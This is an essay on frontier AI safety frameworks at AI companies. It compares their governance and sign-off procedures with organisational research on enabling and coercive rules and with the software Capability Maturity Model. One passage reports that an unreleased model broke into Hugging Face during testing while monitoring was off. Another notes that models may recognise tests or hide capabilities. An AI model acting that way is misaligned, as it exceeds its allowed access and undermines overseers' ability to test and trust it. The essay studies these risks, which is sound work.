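# Frontier safety frameworks at AI companies: an aid to engineers' judgment or box-ticking?

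## What frontier safety frameworks ask AI companies to do

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The main risks are that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks on important infrastructure, or speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. A framework typically describes the level of ability at which each of these becomes a serious danger, commits the company to certain protections once a model reaches that level, and sets out who makes the decision.

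### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. The original paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic named AI Safety Levels. The company also promised to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework.

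The idea became an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more signed later, but fewer companies have published policies than have signed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023 and has since surveyed the published policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

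Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. Anthropic's version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, is its ninth in under three years and follows a thorough rewrite that February.

### What the policies have in common

METR sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine elements and counted how many policies include each.

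| Element | What it covers | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new protections | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on who can use a model and what it will help with | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
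| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that brings out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve policies address accountability and updates, which are easy to promise in general terms. Fewer make the commitments that would constrain a company most. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, and five of the policies did not address full elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do during testing. Without that effort, a company can sincerely conclude that a model is below every threshold when it is not.

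Companies mostly define their thresholds in words, and they describe similar dangers differently. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Google DeepMind's corresponding level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". Somebody has to judge whether test results meet either description. A few companies, including xAI, rely more on numerical scores.

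The requirements that a threshold triggers also vary. OpenAI has two tiers. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning that it could create an unprecedented kind of severe threat, also needs safeguards against that threat during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI therefore has one evaluation gate before release and another that can stop work inside the company. A model may pass an evaluation gate only after specified tests and a decision on the results.

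For years, OpenAI placed no model at Critical, the upper level in its framework. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had done so for the first time, in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### One model's way through the procedure

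Suppose Anthropic has a new model, noticeably better at biology than the last one, and wants to release it. The company's own specialists test it first, and outsiders may test it as well. Some tests measure how well the model answers questions that a weapons maker would face. Others, known as uplift trials, measure how much access to the model helps novices. The testers have to try hard, because a model that fails a task once may succeed on the best of many attempts, or when prompted to reason step by step. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques (Anthropic, 2026).

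The results seldom settle the question alone. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's judgments about Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. (A system card is the report on a model's testing that a company publishes with its release.) Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. It then released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research low, and METR's outside testing produced findings consistent with that rating.

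Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then requires the company to write up its argument in a Risk Report, published every three to six months and covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If a model comes out between reports and is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed for the main risks, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. In-house experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually also consults trusted outside experts.

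The draft and the colleagues' original criticisms go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company carries out the policy. The two can therefore read the objections themselves as well as the drafters' response to them. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release, without a recommendation from a separate committee. Their approval is the sign-off, a named person or body's recorded approval that a gate has been passed.

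Above them are the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors. Both normally receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism after the fact. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Requiring extra approval in this case is sensible, since any company in a race can make the same argument.

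A tester who disagrees with the decision and believes the company broke its policy can report this, anonymously if she likes, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The company must investigate, and the board gets quarterly updates on such reports. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member receives it. The policy's governance rules provide no formal appeal if she thinks everyone followed the steps but still reached a bad conclusion. She can criticise the draft during the internal review, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Trust, but not the tester, can also ask for an external review of a Risk Report.

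OpenAI would put the same model through an extra layer of review. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Who runs the tests also became contentious that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

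Google DeepMind's procedure makes it harder to identify which person is responsible. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The February 2025 version gave three examples of bodies that might approve the plan for a model nearing one of these levels: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It did not specify which would make the final decision.

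### Safety cases

Several of these procedures are moving towards the safety case, which other dangerous industries already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company has to state its conclusion, break it into claims and show what supports each one, so that a critic can attack a particular step. When a company gives only a list of test scores, readers have to work out what the scores imply.

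Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows this structure. Its chapter on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that testers have missed. Four narrower claims support the second of these, including one based on experience with earlier models and another based on the company's alignment tests. The chapter also has a section on how the argument could fail. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

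OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes making the safety argument earlier. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

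OpenAI's proposed sign-off is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone else on the team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the people responsible for the training run must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, any one of whom can veto the run. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are better evidence of what checks the company considers good than of how its checks have worked.

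### One document, several uses

People want different things from a framework. An engineer who tests models can use it to learn what to measure, which results should worry her and whom to tell. A director or safety officer can use it to restrain an executive who wants to release a model before a competitor does. Governments, customers and the public read it as a promise and are somewhat reassured by it. A company can write one document for all of these people, but their uses for it conflict.

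Anthropic's original policy, for example, called for new evaluations every three months. In the first year, one round finished three days late, and Anthropic explained that the testers had used the time to get better results out of the models. It counted the delay as a lapse, then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The change plainly helped the testers, but to anyone relying on the policy as a restraint, the company had missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed. Both descriptions are accurate, and an outsider cannot tell from the policy's text which one better explains the change.

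In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Colleagues and directors need to hear this, but it is less comfortable for a reader who thought the threshold was a fixed line, and a company that cares mainly about reassurance has a motive to leave such statements out. The cases that follow examine when these procedures help capable people make better decisions about dangerous models, and when they mainly produce a record that the company completed the steps.

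The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks uncertain. The policies give good reasons for that judgment. They cover different risks and set different thresholds, so a model could cross a threshold at one company and stay below it at another. In most cases, the company that profits from a release also decides whether the test results allow it, and outsiders see a redacted version of the reasoning. The frameworks also depend on testers noticing what a model can do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company's new monitoring was not running on it. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated the model.

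## How research separates rules that help from rules that coerce

Researchers who study organisations have long disagreed about whether written rules help people do their work or get in the way. Adler and Borys (*Two Types of Bureaucracy*, 1996) argued that both sides had good evidence but had been studying different kinds of rules without distinguishing between them. Their examples come from factories, offices and engineering departments, but their distinction closely fits the question about frontier safety frameworks.

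They study formalization, the extent to which written rules, procedures and instructions govern work. In the survey figures they cite, 80 per cent of employees worked in places with a manual of rules and procedures.

### Conflicting findings

Many studies found that formalization makes employees unhappy. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more written rules were associated with more absence and stress, less innovation, and more staff wanting to leave. Social workers with more rules reported lower job satisfaction and felt more powerless. Much of the research on scientists and engineers similarly concluded that they want autonomy and that procedures make them less committed.

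Other studies found the opposite. Rules can relieve one kind of stress by making people's jobs clearer. In a 1981 study of technical professionals, rules were associated with more conflict between the demands on a person, but they clarified the job enough that people felt less alienated overall. Forest rangers and physicians were more satisfied where their work was more formalized. A 1991 analysis that pooled earlier studies linked formalization to less innovation in most service and not-for-profit organisations, but to more in manufacturing and for-profit ones.

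Researchers usually reconciled such results by saying that the number of rules should suit the task, with many for routine work and few for unpredictable work, and that people suffer when managers impose too many or too few. Adler and Borys accepted this but thought it left out something important, since employees' attitudes differ a great deal even between organisations with the same number of rules and equally routine work. People resent bad rules and barely notice good ones, but nobody had a useful theory of what makes a rule bad.

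### The type of rule and the number of rules

Enabling formalization, in their terms, means procedures designed to help committed people master their tasks and deal with the unexpected. These procedures pass on what earlier staff learned, so newcomers don't have to work it out again. Coercive formalization means procedures designed to force compliance from people whom managers don't trust, as a substitute for the commitment that managers doubt they have.

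An organisation can have many or few rules of either type, which gives four combinations.

| | Enabling | Coercive |
|---|---|---|
| **Few rules** | Organic organisation: skilled people settle most things among themselves | Autocratic organisation: the boss's orders settle most things |
| **Many rules** | Enabling bureaucracy: detailed procedures that staff help to write and improve | Mechanistic bureaucracy: detailed procedures that staff simply have to obey |

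The number of rules a job needs depends largely on how routine the work is. Adler and Borys expected people to respond well to enabling rules, whether there were many or few. Both the number of rules and how enabling they are vary by degree, and plenty of rules fall somewhere between coercive and enabling, where nobody feels strongly about them.

On this account, managers who want motivated staff can keep the rulebook and change its character, although they had often heard that they must cut it. At Toshiba's Fuchu software factory, for example, managers tracked projects daily against targets for cost, output and code reuse, apparently without alienating the programmers. Motorola also combined detailed procedures with commitment and innovation, but similar procedures at Texas Instruments became coercive in the early 1980s.

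Testing a frontier model also mixes routine and unpredictable work. Running a standard set of questions on each new version is routine, but working out why a model suddenly scores worse, and whether the low score is genuine, takes judgment.

### Four features of a helpful procedure

The theory's four features come from research on equipment. A designer can see a machine's operator as a source of errors to keep out, or as someone who will have to step in when the machine fails. In many machine shops, managers locked the control panel so that operators could not meddle with the program. When something went wrong, the operators had to wait for a technician.

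Repair means that the people who use a procedure can fix it, or the work, when it breaks down. The idea is modelled on Xerox's photocopiers, which became so complicated during the 1970s that users who met a paper jam often just walked away. Xerox's engineers had always aimed for a copier that nobody could misuse, but the company gave up that aim and built many prototypes to try out with users. The new design put the parts that users could safely handle at the front, colour-coded, with the technicians' parts behind them, and the display explained each step. Users could now clear paper jams themselves, even if jams were as frequent as before.

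Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that the automatic scoring for a required biology evaluation marks good answers as wrong. Under an enabling procedure, she corrects the scoring, reruns the test and tells whoever maintains it. Under a coercive one, she may well run the test as written and keep quiet, because any deviation looks suspicious.

Internal transparency means that users can see why a rule exists and how well the process it governs is running. Adler and Borys found the opposite at an organisation proud of its certificate under ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Engineers there wrote work procedures that gave no reasons, and workers had to sign them like contracts. Managers said the signatures provided an audit trail if quality problems arose, while workers saw "a way for the higher-ups to cover their asses". Secret and inefficient workarounds were common.

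A product-development manual can be much more useful if it prints the best example so far of each required document next to the blank form, so that engineers can see what good work looks like. At one company, design teams competed to have their documents chosen as the examples for the next edition. A safety framework could include example risk assessments in the same way, though people can also learn from a model answer how to sound rigorous without being rigorous.

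Global transparency means that users can see how their part fits into the whole and what becomes of their input. Some companies run suggestion schemes in which an employee never learns who judged her idea, by what criteria or why it failed. NUMMI, a car plant in Fremont, California, that used Toyota's methods, explained its scheme to everyone in detail. Workers could find out where a suggestion stood in the review, and managers taught people about the production system by explaining the criteria. Under a safety framework with this kind of transparency, a tester who reports a worrying result would learn whether it reached the people who decide on release and what they made of it.

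Flexibility means that users may depart from the standard steps on stated grounds, and that the organisation learns from these departures. One company had a very complex procedure for making minor changes to product designs. A task force found that engineers in a hurry were secretly skipping steps, and that in some cases they could do so safely. The new procedure therefore set out four permitted routes, with guidance on how to choose, so that engineers could take short cuts openly. The company allowed the short cuts only after checking which ones were safe, and this check matters much more when a skipped step might be a test of an AI model's weapons knowledge.

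### Who writes the rules, and how managers use them

The people who will use a procedure should help write it, partly because they are then more likely to accept it and partly because they know things its designers don't. At many car plants, industrial engineers used a handbook to work out the best method for a job, then added up the time for each movement to set a standard time. The methods often failed under real conditions, so foremen let workers improvise. Only the time standard remained in use, as a way to catch slow workers, even though they no longer followed the method it was based on.

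NUMMI got rid of the handbooks and the engineers who used them. Workers and supervisors timed the jobs themselves and agreed on detailed methods. If someone later departed from a method, either that person needed training or the method needed changing. One worker who had worked for General Motors at the same site said he followed the procedure because it made sense.

Whether a procedure helps or coerces people depends partly on how managers use it, so reading a policy isn't enough to tell which it will do. Adler and Borys describe a company that built a tracking system to make its design changes easier to follow. A few months later, under pressure to speed up, some managers were using it to hound their own engineers and criticize rival departments. A senior manager stepped in because he feared staff would start gaming the system. Without his intervention, the same software would have been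 coercive.

Several working conditions make such a slide less likely. In the 1950s, the sociologist Peter Blau found that officials devised good solutions to new problems when they had some job security, a professional attitude, loyalty to an established work group, no basic conflict with management, and problems that bothered them. NUMMI suggested three more conditions: skill, control over the work process, and employee voice, meaning a way for staff to object. Without voice, an absence of open conflict may only mean that people have given up. The most important condition is that staff and the organisation share goals. Adler and Borys concluded that enabling formalization is impossible where those goals diverge.

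They were cautious about how often these conditions hold. Managers have more power than their staff, so they shape the rules and can pass blame down more easily than staff can pass it up. Trusting people with procedures looks naive in such a place. Organisations also become coercive, or stop taking their rules seriously, when they lack outside feedback on whether a procedure achieves its purpose. Rivals and demanding customers usually provide this feedback, and without them people fight over departmental interests. But managers who already hold most of the power may use the outside threat to justify tighter control.

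Other pressures favor rules that help employees. Competition rewards companies that use what their staff know, and automation leaves people with the less predictable problems, which call for skill and discretion. Helping employees is also more respectable than coercing them, so managers who coerce tend to do so quietly. A company's own description of a procedure as a tool for its experts is therefore weak evidence that they find it useful.

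### Rules that nobody follows

*Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (Gouldner, 1954) described three patterns of rules from a study of one industrial plant. In a representative bureaucracy, managers enforce the rules and workers obey them, because the rules serve both. Safety rules are the usual example. In a punishment-centred bureaucracy, managers try to enforce rules that workers resist, such as a ban on taking company property home. In a mock bureaucracy, managers don't enforce the rules and workers don't obey them, as was often the case with no-smoking rules in the 1950s.

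Adler and Borys thought that Gouldner relied too much on whether the two sides' interests conflicted over a given subject, since a badly made rule can itself create the conflict. But his mock pattern covers a third possibility, that a safety framework might neither help nor coerce anyone. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations about Gouldner's book, notes that mock rules usually come from higher up and mean nothing to the people inside, and that workers can impose punishment-centred rules on reluctant managers. Most discussion of coercive rules assumes that managers are coercing workers, but a safety framework may have to constrain the people at the top.

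### Two models of safety rules

Safety researchers have a similar debate. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the literature since 1986 and found two models of how workplace safety rules function. (This is David Borys, not the Bryan Borys of 1996.) In the top-down model, experts devise fixed, comprehensive rules that limit workers' choices, and managers try to eliminate violations. In the bottom-up model, the workers are the experts, rules are local and changeable, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to varied real situations. Hale and Borys drew on both models to propose that organisations write rules and then keep monitoring and adapting them.

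In *Safety regulation*, Hale and Borys, with Mark Adams, apply this work to government regulation and sort rules by how much they leave open. A goal sets a result, such as the maximum amount of mercury a factory may release in a year. A process rule sets out how to reach a decision, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before new work or a safety case for an authority to approve. An action rule prescribes the behaviour itself, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a building site. By this classification, AI companies have written mostly process rules, with a few goals and very few action rules.

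Action rules are easy to check, because an inspector can see that a machine has its guard without waiting for an accident. But an organisation needs many such rules to cover a wide field, and each brings exceptions, including cases where following the rule would be dangerous. Goals and process rules have fewer exceptions, but they give everyone less certainty and depend on people with the time, skill, motivation and authority to turn them into specific behaviour.

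A company that manages its rules well watches how people use them, asks whether a bad rule or a careless person caused a violation, and then either enforces the rule or redesigns it. Hale and colleagues say the people who use the rules should take part, especially professionals such as doctors and pilots, who are used to devising their own routines and tend to regard imposed rules as oversimplified. When detailed rules come from outside, a company can no longer change or scrap the ones that fit badly. Its managers look to the regulator instead of at their own risks, and comply only with the letter of the rules. Small firms often wait for the inspector to tell them what to do.

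According to the same research, some situations push organisations towards fixed action rules. People in an emergency have little time to decide. People in large groups need to predict one another's behaviour, as drivers do by all keeping to one side of the road. Fixed rules also appeal when competitors want everyone held to the same requirements, or when a company and its inspector distrust each other and would argue endlessly over anything vague. An AI company deciding whether to release a model before its rivals, while outsiders doubt its motives, is in several of these situations.

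### Where the theory falls short for safety

Adler and Borys set out to explain how employees feel about rules and did not study accidents. A team of testers might write their own procedures, understand the reasons for them, revise them often and enjoy using them, yet still miss a dangerous ability because nobody thought to test for it. People who believe in a procedure may plausibly apply it more carefully and report its faults sooner. That is a reason to look for the four features, but evidence about outcomes has to come from other sources. Adler and Borys left it to later research to explain why the features should have the effects they predicted and to test whether they do.

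Leinonen (2019), in *How to make sense of enabling vs. coercive formalization?*, found that later researchers variously took the distinction between enabling and coercive rules to be about leadership style, what staff believe managers intend, or the design of the procedure. Most organisations have both kinds of control, and employees often don't experience the supposedly coercive ones as coercive. Adler himself later argued, in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy*, that even where bureaucracy helps employees, they usually experience it as enabling and coercive at once. Labelling a whole safety framework as one or the other will therefore probably be inaccurate, and it is more useful to ask whom each rule helps and whom it restrains.

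A larger gap is that Adler and Borys deliberately left out research on rules as symbols, explaining in a footnote that it dealt little with employees. That research is essential for understanding a published safety policy, because governments and customers read the policy too. In the classic statement, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a responsible organisation. An organisation that has them gains trust and money, whether or not they do any good.

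Their examples include safety departments and, again, no-smoking signs. A sign protects a firm from charges of negligence and, at the extreme, from closure by the state, whether or not anyone enforces it. A mock rule can therefore survive for years because people outside the firm care about it, even when nobody inside does. Economic forecasts can work in the same way. Even if nobody reads or believes them, they reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. After an accident, an AI company could use a long report on a model's dangerous capabilities in the same way.

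Such an organisation has to meet the different demands of ceremony and practical work. It commonly responds by decoupling, or keeping a lasting gap between its formal policy and what its people do. Managers leave the real work to professionals and don't look closely. They make goals vague and count activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals ignore data on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. An AI company could similarly report how many evaluations it had run and say little about whether they would have caught the danger. Staff could then easily slip into ritual compliance, completing the required steps without letting them affect the decision.

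None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan describe people who assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith, and who often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Insiders, boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies all avoid close inspection because it would call that assumption into question. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether society is worse off as a result. They thought decoupling was most likely where outsiders find the product hard to judge, and their examples included research and development units. Outsiders also find it very hard to judge the safety of a new AI model.

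Companies can seldom learn from competition whether a precaution against a rare disaster works, though a car company quickly learns from rivals and customers whether its production methods do. Suppose a company faces a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and an expensive precaution would halve it. The company has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe if it skips the precaution, and about 95 per cent if it takes it. Managers therefore learn almost nothing from ten safe years about whether the precaution was worth having, but they see the delay and expense every quarter.

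The feedback has to come from smaller and more frequent events. A company can study near misses, ask outsiders to try to defeat its safeguards, or check whether a released model can do things its tests missed. These are substitutes for the disaster itself and may mislead. They also depend on people taking them seriously. Blau found that officials solved the problems that bothered them, but a company can explain away a near miss by saying that nothing happened.

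### The case for rigid rules

The theory fits worst where a rule exists to stop something management wants to do. In most of the examples so far, managers write rules for workers. In a frontier safety framework, the most important rules apply to executives, who may want to release a model that the rules would hold back. When they do, they don't fully share the rule's goal, so by Adler and Borys's reasoning, the rule can't work by helping them and has to constrain them instead.

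When a company has spent heavily on a model, a competitor is about to release one, and a test result comes back close to the threshold, everyone involved in the decision can think of a reason why the test overstates the danger. Some of these reasons may be right, but the same people would have been slower to look for faults in a test with a convenient result. A rule that allows for judgment leaves the most room for it when the evidence is unclear and the pressure is greatest. A company that sets its rule a year earlier, before anyone knows which product it will delay, can think about the risk with less at stake.

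Flexibility also weakens a rule over time. Each exception may be sensible on its own but serve as a precedent for the next. The engineers who were skipping steps in the design-change procedure turned out to be partly right, and for minor changes the company could safely learn this from practice. But nobody should learn by trial and error which tests for biological weapons are safe to skip. The freedom to repair a test also needs a limit, since a manager could use it to keep adjusting the scoring until the model passes.

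Firm rules also help the people who have to object. A junior tester who believes that a release is unsafe is in a stronger position if she only has to point out that a required test has not taken place than if she must win an argument about probabilities with the chief executive. A rule that feels coercive to the executive is therefore enabling for the tester. Outsiders can also check whether a company has followed a definite rule without access to all its reasoning, and a competitor might be more willing to hold back if it can see whether others are doing so.

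Drawing on his work on hazardous industries, Andrew Hopkins argues similarly in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* that managing risk and following rules complement each other. But an instruction to manage risk, he says, gives very little guidance to the person who must make the final decision. He therefore recommends that organisations turn their risk analysis into definite rules for that person wherever they can. The summary in *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers* extends this to investment and design decisions, where it is more controversial, and draws on accidents at BP's Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot. Senior managers are responsible for such decisions, as they are for the decision to release an AI model.

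There are serious objections to rigid rules. They reflect what people knew when they wrote them, and knowledge about AI models goes out of date within months. A fixed test may stop measuring anything useful while the company continues to pass it. Experts who have to follow a rule they know is wrong will find ways around it or lose respect for the rules that still matter. A rigid rule will sometimes delay a safe model, which deprives people of its benefits and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. A company that writes its own rules can also rewrite them, so it may stick to them only until the first time that doing so is expensive.

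These objections apply most strongly to rigid instructions on how to test, because testers should be able to replace a bad evaluation quickly. They apply much less to a rule that nobody may release a model before the evaluation is complete, or that an exception needs approval from someone who does not gain by granting it. A company can also allow changes to its thresholds but apply them only to later models, so that no one can change the threshold for the model they are evaluating. Someone must still judge whether an evaluation was good enough, but a rigid rule can determine who makes that judgment and prevent the company from skipping it.

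### Questions for each case

These are the questions to put to a procedure, whether it comes from a hospital, an air force or an AI company:

1. Whose behaviour does the rule govern, and does that person want what the rule is for?
2. Did the people who do the work help to write it?
3. When the procedure or the work went wrong, could they fix it?
4. Could they see the reasons for the rule, and what became of their findings?
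5. Who could allow an exception, on what grounds, and did that person stand to gain from it?
6. What feedback from outside would have shown that the procedure was failing?
7. Did it change a decision, for example by causing a delay, a new safeguard or a refusal?

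## Formal process among software and product developers

Like the engineers who test AI models, software developers have scarce skills and are used to deciding for themselves how to work, and their employers often have to convince outsiders that the work is under control. During the 1990s, many developers became subject to written procedures much longer than any frontier safety framework.

### The Capability Maturity Model

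In the 1980s the US Air Force reviewed seventeen of its major software contracts and found that every project was over budget and late, by 75 per cent on average. The Department of Defense funded a new Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find a more reliable way of working. The institute developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which grades how formally an organisation produces software. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues argued in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1* that developers' fundamental problem was that they could not manage the process, and that better tools were little use in a chaotic project.

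| Level | What the organisation has | Examples of required practices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Few defined processes; success depends on individual heroics | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Basic management of each project's cost and schedule | Project planning, quality assurance |
| 3. Defined | A standard written process that each project adapts | Peer reviews, a training programme |
| 4. Managed | Detailed measurements of process and quality | Quantitative process management |
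| 5. Optimizing | Continuous improvement based on those measurements | Defect prevention |

The scheme specified which practices an organisation needed but let the organisation decide how to carry them out. Government customers soon began choosing suppliers partly by their ratings, pressing first for Level 2 and later for Level 3. Companies therefore had a reason to seek the certificate even if they did not want the process.

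Adler's *Beyond Hacker Idiocy* examined how developers responded to formal process. Adler had helped devise the theory of enabling and coercive rules, so he was partly testing his own idea. In late 1999 he interviewed 15 to 22 people in each of four units of a large software services firm he calls GCC, or 60 to 88 people in total, including both managers and developers. Each interview lasted about an hour. Each unit, or "program", ran a series of projects for a long-standing client. Program A was at Level 5 and Program C reached it shortly afterwards, while Programs B and D were at Level 3. Programs A and C wrote software that supported products whose faults could kill people.

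Program C's written process took up about eight feet of shelf space. It had separate instructions for high-level design, two kinds of low-level design and two kinds of code review, most of them several pages long. A developer at Program B complained of spending two days documenting code that took two hours to write, though Adler suspected some exaggeration.

### What developers valued and resented

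Many developers nevertheless thought the procedures made their work easier. A tester at Program C, who had come from a small firm with no design reviews and constant rework, liked knowing exactly where a project stood. Others valued common definitions of tasks, or records that helped whoever worked on the code next.

The process also gave junior staff some protection. A manager at Program D had once worked for a boss who demanded reports by five o'clock without explanation. The manager thought formal reviews made it harder for such a boss to behave this way because arbitrary orders soon came to light, although the same measurements could also give a bully "a club". This modestly supports the view that firm rules strengthen people who may have to object.

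Developers resented paperwork that seemed to have no purpose. They filled in electronic forms, then had to print and sign them, and one suspected that this was more about accountability than quality. At Program B, a procedure intended to protect quality required programmers to write a whole new package for each new subroutine (a self-contained piece of code). They would go a long way to avoid creating one, even when the code suffered. An AI company could cause the same problem by requiring a long write-up for every new evaluation, since testers might then keep stretching old evaluations instead of creating new ones.

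Some of the effort was for show. Staff in the two Level 3 units often described written processes that people didn't consistently follow. One developer at Program D said that an outside evaluation had made them update their documents but had not really changed how they worked. Adler heard less about this gap in the Level 5 units. A process engineer who had worked in both kinds of unit compared an evaluation to a college exam, which makes students learn a great deal in the final week. He thought managers could use an evaluation to get people learning or to put banners on the walls.

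### What the better units did

Adler attributed the difference mainly to participation. Program A had more than a hundred standards and procedures, but each project adapted them through what the company called the Tailoring Cycle. Quality staff and the project manager first worked out which procedures the project needed. The managers, often with their senior developers, then revised or wrote them. Everyone affected could comment on the drafts before a review board approved the result. Quality staff later audited the project against the version it had chosen.

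One developer commented bluntly that the writers of an overly detailed draft had forgotten to explain how to brush one's teeth. The same developer later asked outside contractors to help adapt the rules, and they complained about the extra work. After about a year, one of the loudest complainers came back to say thank you and admitted that they would have ignored rules written by someone else.

This freedom had limits that matter for safety. The project set its procedures in advance, a separate board approved them, and auditors held people to them. An AI company could similarly let testers adapt its evaluations, provided they did so before anyone knew how the model would score.

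GCC's managers also had a strong reason to consult their staff. Programmers had earlier refused to adopt Ada, a programming language managers liked for the control it gave them, and the managers gave in. Government contracts kept salaries below commercial levels, so the company had to be a good place to work to keep its staff. Program D eventually dismissed a technically gifted manager after perhaps two years of complaints about his autocratic style. AI engineers may have similar bargaining power, but they can just as easily use it to resist necessary rules.

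### How much the interviews prove

Participation may not explain the whole difference between the units. Programs A and C had each served the same customer for about thirty years. Program D used a wider range of technologies than Program C, and they changed faster. Program B had strained relations with its client. People who disliked structure tended to leave or never fitted in, so Adler was partly interviewing people the system suited.

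Program A's own survey has a similar weakness. Among staff who had been through a CMM audit, 79 per cent thought the effort well worth it, against 58 per cent of the others. But only 260 of the 850 people who received the survey replied, and those who had worked hard to pass an audit had some reason to think well of it. Adler, McGarry and Irion-Talbot reported much the same experience at two units of Computer Sciences Corporation that reached Level 5, but their article is not much of an independent check because Adler co-wrote it.

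There is some evidence beyond opinion. Program A calculated that productivity and quality had each improved by about 10 per cent a year across some thirty projects. Adler also cites a study of thirty projects at a large IT firm, which estimated that moving from Level 1 to Level 3 reduced the labour needed by 17 per cent and raised the amount of code per error nearly sevenfold. That study is real evidence for the scheme, although firms that reach high levels may differ from those that don't. A long-standing critic on the website Satisfice had concluded early on that nobody had offered any real evidence or credible theory for the scheme. Even in the Level 5 units, a minority thought most of the benefit came by Level 3 and the higher levels mainly added cost.

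These figures measure cost, speed and ordinary coding errors, which show up far sooner than disasters do. None of them measures whether disasters were avoided, even for the units whose software carried a risk to life.

### Enabling and coercive at once

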